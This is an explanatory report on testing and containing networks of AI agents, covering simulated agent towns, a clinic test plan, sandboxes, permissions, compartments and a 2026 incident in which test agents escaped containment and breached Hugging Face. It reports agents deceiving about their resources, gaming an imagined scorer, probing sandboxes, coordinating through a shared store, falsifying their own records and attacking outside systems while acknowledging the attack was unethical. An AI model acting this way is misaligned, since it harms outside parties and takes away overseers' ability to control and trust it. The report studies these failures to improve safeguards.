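In the Claude town, all ten agents survived and committed no crimes. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* reports that the Grok agents committed 183 crimes and were all dead within four days. All the Gemini agents survived, despite 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts. The GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules but never cast a vote, and none survived the full 15 days. Three agents survived in the mixed town. The differences in crime were visible within the first week. In the mixed town, however, crime rose quickly and then levelled off, so a short test would have made the trend look worse than it was.

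Akkil and colleagues conclude from the mixed town that an agent's behaviour depends partly on its neighbours. This is plausible, but their evidence is weaker than the press coverage suggests. Verdict reported that Claude agents took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town, but the researchers counted only three violations in 8,168 actions by its two Claude agents, all by the same agent. The larger change was an improvement in the Grok agents, whose violation rate fell from 4.6% among themselves to 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the "low-violation majority" around them, but elsewhere they call the population of the same town a "high-violation majority". One run with two or three agents per model isn't enough to show which description is right, or whether the neighbours were responsible at all.

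In September Emergence AI, the company behind the study, released a second one that added shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes seven identical worlds that ran for 16 days, while *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reports eight simulations. In one simulation, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to delete a member. *Нова притеснителна симулация*, from the Bulgarian news site Actualno, adds that the agents' language changed in every world. GPT-5.5 agents dropped grammar and shortened their messages, while Gemini agents became wordy and full of jargon. The Grok-only world again ended on the fourth day.

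Shocks are a good addition to a long test because they show whether a network recovers. The results need careful interpretation, though. Emergence said that agents tried to conceal their activities, but the agents may have shortened their messages for efficiency. The company sells agent systems to businesses, and its chief executive, Satya Nitta, argues that agents need a separate safety layer based on formal verification, meaning mathematical proof of what a system can and cannot do. Alarming results from models without such a layer support his argument. That commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong, and the company released its prompts and logs for the first study so that others could check them.

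### How many times to repeat the run

Ten agents that spend 15 days together do not provide ten independent observations. They influence one another, so for questions about the network the whole town is a single observation. Long runs therefore produce little evidence for their cost, and experimenters have mostly had to choose between long runs and many runs:

| Experiment | Agents in a run | Length of a run | Runs |
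|---|---|---|---|
| Akkil and colleagues, simulated towns | 10 | 15 days | Several per town, with figures from one |
| Bansal and colleagues, simulated market | 132 or 400 in the main markets | One round of shopping | 5 per experiment |
| Anthropic, clashing instructions | 3 | 4 hours | 120 per model |
| Hammond and colleagues, driving | 2 | One road scene | 40 per pair of models |

Whenever Akkil and colleagues repeated a town, its broad outcome was the same, but the numbers varied. The researchers make no statistical claims about which model is best.

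Starting every run from the same position lets a tester change one thing and see what difference it makes. It can also hide how much depends on the starting position. Language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, as Reid and colleagues point out, so a clinic that tests the same 300 requests every time may learn a lot about those requests and not much about patients. It should repeat some runs exactly and reword the requests in others. (How many clean runs are enough to justify going ahead is a question about readiness.)

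### What to count

A network can complete every task and still serve people badly. Bansal and colleagues avoided counting completed orders and measured what each customer gained:

gain = (value of the order, if it meets every requirement) − (price paid)

The researchers value a meal at twice its usual price if it meets all of the customer's requirements, and at zero if it doesn't. If a meal usually costs $20, a customer who gets everything she asked for at $18 gains $40 − $18 = $22. If her agent instead buys a $15 meal at a restaurant without the parking she needs, she loses $15. Both orders would count as successes if the test measured only whether orders were completed.

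The market's most striking flaw was that agents favored the first offer they received. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. This does no harm when the offers are equally good, but it hurts customers when a better offer arrives later. For example, a clinic that answered in one second could win patients from a better clinic that took ten.

It also helps to compare the network with a simpler system, such as a single agent. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options. The facts all four shared pointed to the wrong option, but the agents' private facts, taken together, pointed to the right one. Over 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If one agent can lawfully see everything it needs, splitting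 the job among several agents may make the results worse.

Misconduct is harder to count. The Claude town had no crimes, but it had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, agents begged for credits and claimed to have none when the ledger showed they had some. Akkil and colleagues used another model to look for deception, and it flagged 28 statements in the mixed town as possibly deceptive. A check against the town's records confirmed 12, and some of the others were true reports of thefts and fires. A clinic that relied on an AI judge alone might shut down a sound network because its agents were reporting problems honestly.

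### How well a test predicts behaviour in use

A test's validity here means how well its result predicts what the network will do in use. Network tests have low validity for several reasons.

The other parties in a test are usually simulated. Bansal and colleagues invented their customers and restaurants, and no agent in their market learned from one purchase to the next. Real businesses would notice that the first offer wins and start competing on speed. A clinic that writes its own stand-in for the insurer's agent will probably make it use "authorised" in the clinic's sense, so the test will miss the misunderstanding it was meant to find.

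Tests are also short compared with actual use. Fifteen days is long for an experiment, but a clinic's network would run for years and accumulate memories, workarounds and special cases.

Agents may also act differently when they detect a test. A model learns from text that includes accounts of AI tests, and it may respond to signs such as patients with joke names or a calendar with no history. It might then behave more carefully than usual, or treat the situation as a game and take risks that it wouldn't take with a real patient. The agents in Emergence's towns had a tool for punching their neighbours, and some of their violence may reflect how models play characters in a story. That violence would be weak evidence of how they book appointments. Testers can check for this effect by running the same cases twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible. If the behaviour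 changes, the more artificial version is a poor guide, but unchanged behaviour may only mean that the agents recognised both versions as tests.

Finally, a network's members change after the test. The insurer could replace its model overnight, leaving the clinic with a test result for a network that no longer exists. Emergence's first study used Gemini 3 Flash, and its second, four months later, used Gemini 3.5 Flash.

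The words people use to describe results can also mislead. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) teaches students to question claims that borrow human concepts such as collective intelligence. Emergence's description of the Claude town as "deliberative democracy" is one such claim, since 98% of the votes there were in favour.

Researchers can make a test more realistic by using real software and communication channels. From 2 to 22 February, *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied live OpenClaw agents with lasting memory, tools and messaging. It presents 16 case studies and classes eight as harmful, four as community-related and four as defensive. Case studies like these are good evidence that something can happen, but they can't show how often it will.

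Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, conclude that testing before deployment has fundamental limits. Scientists do not understand the behaviour of language models well enough to rely on any single test, so Reid and colleagues recommend combining methods with different weaknesses, such as simulations, data from actual operation, comparisons with a baseline and deliberate attacks by testers, while gradually increasing exposure to possible harm. Some of this evidence can come only from use. Their paper covers networks in which one organisation controls every agent, and the argument is stronger for a clinic that controls only its own.

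A simulation can rule out bad designs without much effort, even if passing it proves little. In a simulation by Bansal and colleagues, showing customers' agents 100 search results instead of 3 reduced the customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A company designing a market could learn from this to try shorter lists before any real customer overpaid.

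Both sides can be right, because a failure is usually more informative than a pass. If the real booking agent sends one simulated patient's records to another, the design has a fault, however artificial the rest of the test was. A pass shows only that the network didn't fail under the tested conditions. The exception is a failure caused by the stand-ins. Emergence used cheaper models to save money, and a clinic that did the same for its simulated patients might reject a good network because those models performed poorly.

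### A test plan for the clinic

The numbers in this plan are invented, but a real plan could have the same structure. The clinic and the insurer connect copies of their agents to a simulated calendar and claims system that contain no real patient data. Each run covers four simulated weeks in which 300 patients' agents compete for 500 appointments at five clinics. Every agent keeps its memory throughout a run and loses it before the next. Half the runs of each kind repeat the same requests exactly, and the other half reword them.

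| Patients' agents | Runs | What the runs might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| All on one model | 20 | Floods of identical requests |
| Four different models | 20 | Clashing interpretations of the same terms |
| Mixed models, with 10%, 20% or 30% holding slots at all five clinics | 30 | The point where other patients can no longer book |
| Mixed models, with 5% lying about approvals or asking for other people's records | 20 | Deception and leaks |
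| Mixed models, while the insurer's agent fails for a day and returns with a different model | 20 | Poor recovery, and dependence on one version |
| Mixed models, with obvious signs of a test | 20 | Behaviour that changes under observation |

If each patient takes about 20 steps and each step needs one model call, the 130 runs need about 780,000 calls. That is close to the 850,000 that Actualno reports for Emergence's September study. It is too many for one clinic, so the insurer should probably pay for the tests and share the results with every clinic it connects.

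The main measure is the share of patients who get a suitable appointment and a correct bill. The clinic also counts unused slots, records that reach the wrong party, and decisions that a receptionist cannot explain from the messages. It checks all of these against the imitation calendar and claims system rather than relying on an AI judge. For a baseline, receptionists handle the same 300 requests by phone.

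The clinic and the insurer write down in advance which results would stop the project:

- One patient's records reach somebody who should not have them, even in a single run.
- More than 3 patients in 300 get a wrong bill on average, or more than the receptionists' own errors produce.
- Ordinary patients cannot book when 20% of agents hold extra slots. With no limit on bookings this result is almost certain, since the agents would try to hold 540 of the 500 slots, so the clinic should limit each patient to one before it starts.
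- The agents behave noticeably better when the signs of a test are obvious.
- The insurer will not supply its actual agent, or will not promise to announce changes to it.

Any of these stops the project until somebody fixes the cause. The whole set of runs then starts again, because a repair to one agent can change how the others behave.

The clinic also needs to know how good its test is. Someone outside the test team plants 20 faults in copies of the network, such as a changed meaning of "authorised" or a calendar that updates an hour late, and the team tries to find them. If it finds 15, the estimated detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 89%. That whole interval is above the 46% that the clinic needed when it put the chance of a sound network at 85%, though the estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones. If the team finds only 12, the interval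 runs from about 39% to 78%. Its lower end is below 46%, so the clinic should improve the test before it connects any patients.

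## Containing a network: sandboxes, permissions and controlled channels

A test that finds 15 of 20 planted faults probably misses some real ones too. Containment reduces the damage from missed faults by limiting what agents can reach. The clinic can run each agent in a sandbox, restrict what it may do, separate groups of agents into compartments, and put a boundary around the whole network.

Tomašev and colleagues favour many layers of defence because no single layer is likely to be enough. They note that layers work best when they fail for different reasons. For example, two layers that use the same model to recognise attacks could miss the same ones.

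### A sandbox for each agent

The clinic's booking agent might run on an isolated virtual computer that can connect only to the calendar and the insurer's agent. If a malicious message hijacks the agent, the attacker can't use it to read the payroll or install software.

A sandbox can also limit what the agent knows. A clinic's booking agent that keeps every patient's conversation in one memory may repeat one patient's details to another, and instructing it not to is unreliable. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which models summarising meetings between several parties leaked private information at a rate of about 40%, despite explicit privacy instructions. Keeping a separate memory for each patient removes the opportunity. The clinic can also give the agent placeholders, so that it arranges an appointment for "patient 17" and an ordinary program fills in the name after checking that the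 recipient may see it.

Containment makes agents less flexible. An agent that can't browse the web can't tell a patient which bus goes to the clinic, and someone has to set up every new tool by hand.

Sandboxes can fail because of flaws in their software or because the agent gains new connections while it runs. It might follow a link that another agent sent, or add a tool from a public directory, and gain ways to act that nobody reviewed. Reid and colleagues call this substrate escape. They recommend containment testing, in which human testers play the part of the model and try to break out. Tomašev and colleagues want a sandbox for every agent in a market, but concede that strictly containing an individual agent may not be fully achievable.

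### Permissions limited to the task and checked at every use

A sandbox determines which systems an agent can reach, and permissions determine what it may do there. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. For example, a booking agent needs to create and move appointments, but it doesn't need to export the whole calendar.

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026 with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The paper uses an invented case to show what can happen without least privilege. An organisation has an agent manage purchasing. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the purchasing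 agent's output and stop questioning it.

An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses. Through the tool, the attacker gains all the agent's privileges and can change contracts and approve payments. No alarm sounds, and the logs look normal because they show a trusted agent using its own permissions.

Security specialists call this a confused deputy attack, in which someone without authority gets a trusted program to act for them. Excess privilege let the attacker approve payments, and inherited trust could spread the damage to agents that the attacker never touched. If one agent had compared suppliers and another had made payments after checking each against a signed contract, the attacker could still have distorted a comparison, but would have had to get past the contract check to steal money.

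Reid and colleagues say language models are especially prone to this because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever sends an instruction. They recommend narrowing authority each time one agent delegates to another. When the booking agent asks the billing agent about a patient's cover, it should pass on only the permission to look up that patient.

The timing of the check also matters. In another invented case from Reid and colleagues, a company mistakenly authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. Because the seller is a different company, the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process to get out of it.

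Computers can check permissions quickly, but people have to do most of the work, which is writing the rules and updating them whenever a job changes. If the rules are too strict, staff will be tempted to grant broad access to get their work done, which is how the trouble with the purchasing agent began.

Permissions also fail because they govern actions and not the reasons for them. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs software updates and has write access to every file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. It does both, deleting logs that might have been evidence. Narrower permissions would have prevented this, but an agent that needs permission to cancel appointments can always cancel the wrong one. Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, for example if one agent can read medical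 records and another can email outsiders.

The guidance advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Medical records are sensitive, so a clinic following this advice could let its agents exchange appointment times with the insurer but would have to keep diagnoses out of the network. That would rule out much of what the insurer is offering.

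### Compartments within the network

Compartments divide a network into groups with a few controlled connections between them. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, agents that run code can't directly contact agents that hold data. They have to send their requests through a slow, monitored gateway.

Compartments greatly reduce the number of links in a network. If 100 agents are all linked to one another, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 links. If the same agents are split into ten groups of ten, each group has 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 internal links, or 450 in all. One gateway between each pair of groups adds another 45, for a total of 495, a tenth as many. A security team could plausibly study the 45 gateways closely.

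This does not prove that the risk also falls by 90%, because every agent can still reach every other agent through a gateway. How much damage an attack does depends on how often the gateways stop it. Suppose an attacker who takes over one agent always gets the rest of its group, and has one chance to pass each gateway out of any group it controls:

| Chance that a gateway lets the attack through | Average number of agents lost, out of 100 |
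|---|---|
| 100% | 100 |
| 10%, independently for each gateway | 30 |
| 1%, independently for each gateway | 11 |
| 10%, but all gateways fail together | 19 |

All four networks have 495 links. The last network loses fewer agents on average than the one whose gateways each fail independently 10% of the time, but it loses all 100 agents one time in ten, while the network with independent gateways does so less than one time in a hundred. A planner who worries most about total failure should avoid running the same filter on every gateway.

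Dividing a network into compartments slows work and limits cooperation between agents. If most jobs need agents from several compartments, staff will be tempted to build shortcuts between them, so the compartments should match how the work is organised. A clinic with three agents may gain little from compartments, but an insurer that serves a thousand clinics could use them to stop a fault at one clinic from reaching the rest.

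Compartments can also fail through links that nobody accounted for. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another, while looking for the list, created an empty file with the same name. Agents that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Gateways between the agents would not have helped if they had still shared a file system.

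### A boundary around the whole: sandboxed agent markets

The outermost layer separates the network from the rest of the world. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. Its permeability is the extent to which events inside the sandbox can affect the outside world, and vice versa. Tomašev and colleagues also distinguish economies that somebody designed from those that emerge by accident. They expect an accidental and highly permeable economy unless there is a change of course. If the sandbox were fully permeable, agents would simply take part in the human economy.

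A sealed market is the other extreme. The clinic's test network is nearly sealed, since its patients and calendar are simulated. Tomašev and colleagues think that high-risk sectors may need to test agents this way first. But a permanently sealed market would be useless, because no real patient could get an appointment.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose a semi-permeable market, whose designers define, monitor and control every channel in or out. Suppose five clinics and several insurers set one up. Agents inside can't browse the web, but they get outside information through vetted gateways, such as one that supplies the insurers' current rules. The market also screens incoming text for hidden instructions, which attackers can plant in web pages and databases to hijack agents that read them. A person checks consequential actions, such as payments, messages to outsiders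 and running code, before they affect real systems.

Each agent has to register a role and the legal identity of its owner before it can enter the market. The market's software then ties the agent's permissions to its role, so a booking agent can look up appointments but can't approve a claim. The operator also keeps the details of its monitoring secret from the agents, which makes the monitoring harder to evade.

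The market would also limit growth in capability. If one agent created new agents too quickly, a group used too much computing power, or success on test tasks suddenly jumped, the operator could quarantine the agents involved and ration their resources. In an emergency, it could disable the tools that agents use to modify themselves. These controls are meant for the patchwork AGI scenario, and the clinics might never need them. They could also produce false alarms, since success on test tasks would also jump if an insurer introduced a better model.

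Agents might have their own currency, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest in the earlier paper, with some human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money. They are concerned about something like the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that automated trading is thought to have set off. A separate currency would give people some time to stop a crash among agents before it reached anyone's bank account. This protection would weaken as more of the economy moved into the agents' market. If 2% of patients booked clinic appointments through that market, receptionists could take over when it failed, but if 90% did, the clinics would fail too.

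Safety checks at the boundary make an agent slower and more expensive, so it may lose business to agents without them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but they admit that the risks of complex tasks are hard to price in advance.

No participant can maintain the boundary alone. If four of five clinics follow the rules but the fifth connects its agent to the open web, the web can reach all five through that agent. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues call permeability a collective property for this reason. People can choose how permeable the boundary is only if they coordinate.

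### The leakage problem

An agent market is valuable because it can affect the real world, but harm can escape through every channel that lets it do so. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. A clinic, for example, has to name a treatment to ask an insurer about it. If the request form has a box for notes, a faulty agent could paste in the patient's full history, and a hijacked one could write instructions meant to hijack the insurer's agent. The clinic could remove the box, but then patients with unusual cases would have to wait for a phone call.

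One partial solution is to narrow the channel, which limits how much information can escape. A reply that can only be "yes" or "no" carries at most one bit, whereas a 1,000-character note has room for a name, a diagnosis and a card number. But a narrow channel doesn't limit how much harm one message can do, since a single "yes" can approve a $40,000 operation.

Human checks are meant to catch harmful messages, but people can't check everything. If agents in the market send out 1,000 actions a day and a careful check takes five minutes, checking them all takes about 83 hours. Reid and colleagues suggest letting software approve low-risk actions that can be reversed, and sending unusual or irreversible ones to people. If those are 5% of the actions, checking them takes about four hours. The rule that sorts the actions then becomes the weak point. For example, if payments under $500 skip the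 human check, a hijacked agent can make a hundred payments of $499 without anyone reviewing them.

A cooling-off period helps with some actions. If a payment takes a day to clear, for example, the payer has a day to cancel it. This doesn't work for data, because a clinic can't take back a diagnosis once an insurer's agent has received it. The clinic should therefore be stricter about the data it sends than about payments it can still cancel.

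Tomašev and colleagues recommend building and comparing several kinds of market, starting with narrow uses that people can control. They don't claim to have solved the leakage problem.

### Whether a network is easier to govern than one powerful system

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI. The comparison is a little unfair, since the developer of a single system could put it behind the same gateways and human checks. It would be better to ask whether splitting the work among many agents helps when the outer boundary is the same.

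Splitting work among agents creates messages that people can inspect. If a claims agent tells a payment agent to pay the same bill twice, the log will contain both instructions, while a single system might make the same mistake somewhere in a long computation. But messages don't always reveal what agents are doing. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment could collude without private messages, so a log of those messages would have been empty. The model inside each agent is also as opaque as any other of its kind.

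The other advantage is that a market's operator can change the rules for everyone at once. This also makes the operator a target. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a collective of agents, could capture the central infrastructure and disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons. Spreading control among several operators would reduce that danger but make it slower to change a rule. (The developer of a single powerful system is a similar target.)

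The claim is plausible for a designed market where every agent must register before trading. It is much weaker for an accidental and permeable economy, which the same researchers expect by default. They also support the claim with argument rather than an experiment. Someone could test it by giving the same claims-processing work to one agent and to a network, putting both behind identical gateways, planting the same faults in each, and counting how many faults reviewers find in an hour.

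### Locking down an agent that meets strangers

When a clinic's agent deals with strangers on the open web, there is no market operator or outer boundary, but the clinic can still restrict its own agent. Reid and colleagues describe doing this by giving the agent few tools, a narrow goal, written procedures and a fixed set of documents to answer from. Their examples include agents that help shoppers choose from a catalogue and agents that turn submitted insurance claims into structured data.

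The clinic's public agent might be able to show free appointments, book one per patient and send a confirmation, but have no access to medical records. If a stranger's agent sent a persuasive request for a record, the clinic's agent would have no way to comply. Such limits work best when they are built into the software around the model, since a clever message might get the model to ignore an instruction but can't give it a tool it doesn't have.

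These restrictions make the agent much less useful. A patient who wants to see the same doctor as last time would have to speak to a receptionist, because the agent can't look up who that doctor was. Reid and colleagues think the approach suits simple, high-volume tasks that need a bit more flexibility than ordinary software offers. They also describe an opposite approach, in which broadly capable agents establish trust through shared voluntary standards, but most of the infrastructure for that is still immature.

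Restricting one agent doesn't restrict the other agents it interacts with. Someone with a hundred false identities could still book a hundred appointments through a clinic's agent that followed its rules each time.

### What mathematics rules out

Containment has a theoretical limit. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. Their proof builds on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem in the 1930s, which showed that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

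The proof goes like this:

1. Suppose there were a perfect harm checker, which could take any program and its input and say whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if *T* stops, and causes none if *T* runs forever, because it never gets to the harmful part.
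4. The harm checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether *T* stops. It would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there can be no perfect harm checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence (a system far more intelligent than any human) by assuming that it can run any program and that its input can be as complex as the state of the world. They call it containable only if there is a way to stop it whenever it would do harm and let it act otherwise.

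This definition is very demanding because it requires a checker to stop every harmful action without blocking any harmless ones. Containment becomes possible again if people are willing to block some harmless actions. A checker that blocks everything never lets harm through, although it is useless. A more practical example is a calendar connection with no command for deleting records. It prevents deletion whatever the model tries to do, so nobody has to predict the model's behaviour, but it will also block some deletions that would have been fine.

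*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, raises a different objection, that the theorem is about arbitrary programs while engineers work with particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Designers could also build an advanced AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. The objection is right about the theorem but less reassuring about today's agents, many of which write and run new programs as part of their work. CSER also accepts that complex systems may be unpredictable in practice even when no theorem rules out predicting them.

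Alfonseca and colleagues say that approximate solutions are possible, with an error rate that could be very small but never zero. People already use billions of programs without proof that they are safe. Alfonseca and colleagues are unsure whether this practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, but a clinic's booking agent is much closer to ordinary software.

How often harmful actions get past the clinic's gateway depends on the number of attempts as well as the gateway's error rate. Suppose the gateway wrongly passes one harmful action in 10,000. If a hijacked agent tries 1,000 an hour, one will get through about every ten hours. If the clinic limits the agent to ten outgoing actions a day, the average wait is 1,000 days, or nearly three years. This assumes the attacker doesn't learn from failed attempts, so the real wait would probably be shorter.

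## Where containment failed in 2026

The agents that got from OpenAI's tests into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 tried a great many times to get out and told each other what worked. This is the best-documented containment failure, because OpenAI published a long technical report and let outsiders examine the agents' records. Much of the failure was organisational, since people at OpenAI saw parts of the problem as early as May but the tests continued.

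### The separation that the tests assumed

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. During the tests, it switches off the filters that normally block hacking so that it can measure the model's own ability.

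About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with its safeguards on. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

The sandboxes were supposed to cut the agents off from the internet, from OpenAI's internal systems and from each other. But the agents needed software to work with, so their sandboxes fetched it from a shared internal store, and until early July many of them used the same login. The store was not designed to hide one user's activity from another, so an agent using only the access OpenAI had given it could leave a note there that any other agent could find. The agents had to exploit previously unknown flaws in the store to reach the internet, but not to communicate with each other.

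### From one message to 700 attackers

On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Some of the benchmark's tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI says in its August technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to start probing its sandbox.

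On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for ideas in the store. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They divided up the work and agreed on words for pausing or vetoing a step. One agent with a large budget handed out roughly a tenth of the assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, which makes this an example of emergent behaviour.

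The agents were trying to get a passing score on impossible tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected an automated scorer to reject any answer they had got in the wrong way. They spent days trying to fool this check, although OpenAI had not set one up and they could have passed by submitting their answers.

On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face logins that users had accidentally exposed online. The next morning it took internal data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack. About 700 eventually took part. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because it might help the group.

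The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they mainly wanted clues about how the scorer worked. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them.

The 1,200 agents on the message board were at most about 6% of those OpenAI launched, so testing agents one at a time would probably have made this behaviour look uncommon. But METR looked at 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, and over 90% of them joined. Selection explains some of this, since most of the agents that found the board were already looking for a way to cheat. But many had been working on other projects until they read about the breakthrough.

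Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, stopped at the same moment. OpenAI did not knowingly end the attack, and METR doesn't know why the agents stopped, though it suspects that some outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories.

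### Ten weeks of signs

The first message between agents that OpenAI has found dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked whether anyone had a file that its task needed. OpenAI had four chances to notice that something was wrong before it understood what had happened:

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents exchange notes in the store and reach the internet | An internal team sees an agent doing both |
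| 27 June | An alarm reports agents scanning the research network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym agents that are using the store as a message board, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic brings down the store | Responders find that agents have administrator control, take the store offline and rebuild it |
| 19 July | An alarm reports unusual activity linked to the store | OpenAI investigates and stops the ExploitGym tests |

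The alarm on 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. It came two weeks beforehand, and the responders already knew that supposedly isolated agents were communicating with each other.

After the outage in July, responders closed the route that had given agents administrator control and removed the shared login from new tests. The rebuild also wiped the agents' messages. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. The repair therefore left agents able to communicate. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to leave notes in the rebuilt store.

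The delay may also have made the model's behaviour worse. The research model had been in training while the first message board was open, and an agent that solves a training task through a forbidden shortcut can still earn a reward, which makes it more likely to take the shortcut again. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, had risen sharply.

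Shutting down the earlier agents did not remove the keys and code they had stored. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found the keys and code and used them to regain administrator access.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised all this as a failure to act on several warnings. That seems fair, although the warnings are easier to connect now than when separate teams each knew of one.

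### Who told whom

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it and reported it to law enforcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. When OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, nobody connected the two events. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had saved, and they called Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins because an attacker had taken them, and had also found the address of OpenAI's store in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, eight days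 after the attack had ended and eight weeks after one of its teams first saw the message board.

It took investigators another five weeks to get a fuller picture. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and ended with about 1,300, covering the vast majority of the agents involved. Each return visit substantially changed their understanding, so a report written after the first visit would have been much less reliable.

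The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These reviewing agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. METR noticed no lies in the reviewing agents' analysis but was not confident it would have caught any. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained small tests in which agents had falsified part of their own record. The broad sequence of events is still well supported, because the investigators could trace most messages to the agents that wrote them.

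OpenAI and METR had agreed to limit the investigation to the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. The investigation did not cover how OpenAI handled the warnings, whether its safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes would help, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The account of the missed warnings is therefore OpenAI's own. What it includes is credible because it embarrasses OpenAI, but outsiders have not checked what it might leave out.

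METR has called for investigations that go further, for instance by tracing bad behaviour to particular training runs and asking whether the developer's fixes address the cause. The Decoder reports that these could take weeks or months. OpenAI also revised its public account as it learned more. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later added the limited use of four accounts on outside services, and argues that dated corrections like this are better than silent ones.

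### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, and soon after it removed the shared store from the research environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. It now requires risky code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so a single flaw should no longer be enough for the code to reach the internet. It is also building a tool that can halt tests across the company.

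Automated monitors now read the reasoning and actions of many agents, and OpenAI wants them to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most useful change may be that staff paged about a serious alarm are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued even after responders had confirmed what the agents were doing.

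OpenAI says these monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it in hindsight about a case it already understood. An alarm did go off two weeks before the attack, and people looked into it. It is still unclear whether staff will stop an expensive experiment on a suspicion, and keep doing so after the first few false alarms. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI also paused training of its latest models in September, saying it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

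### Other failures in the same year

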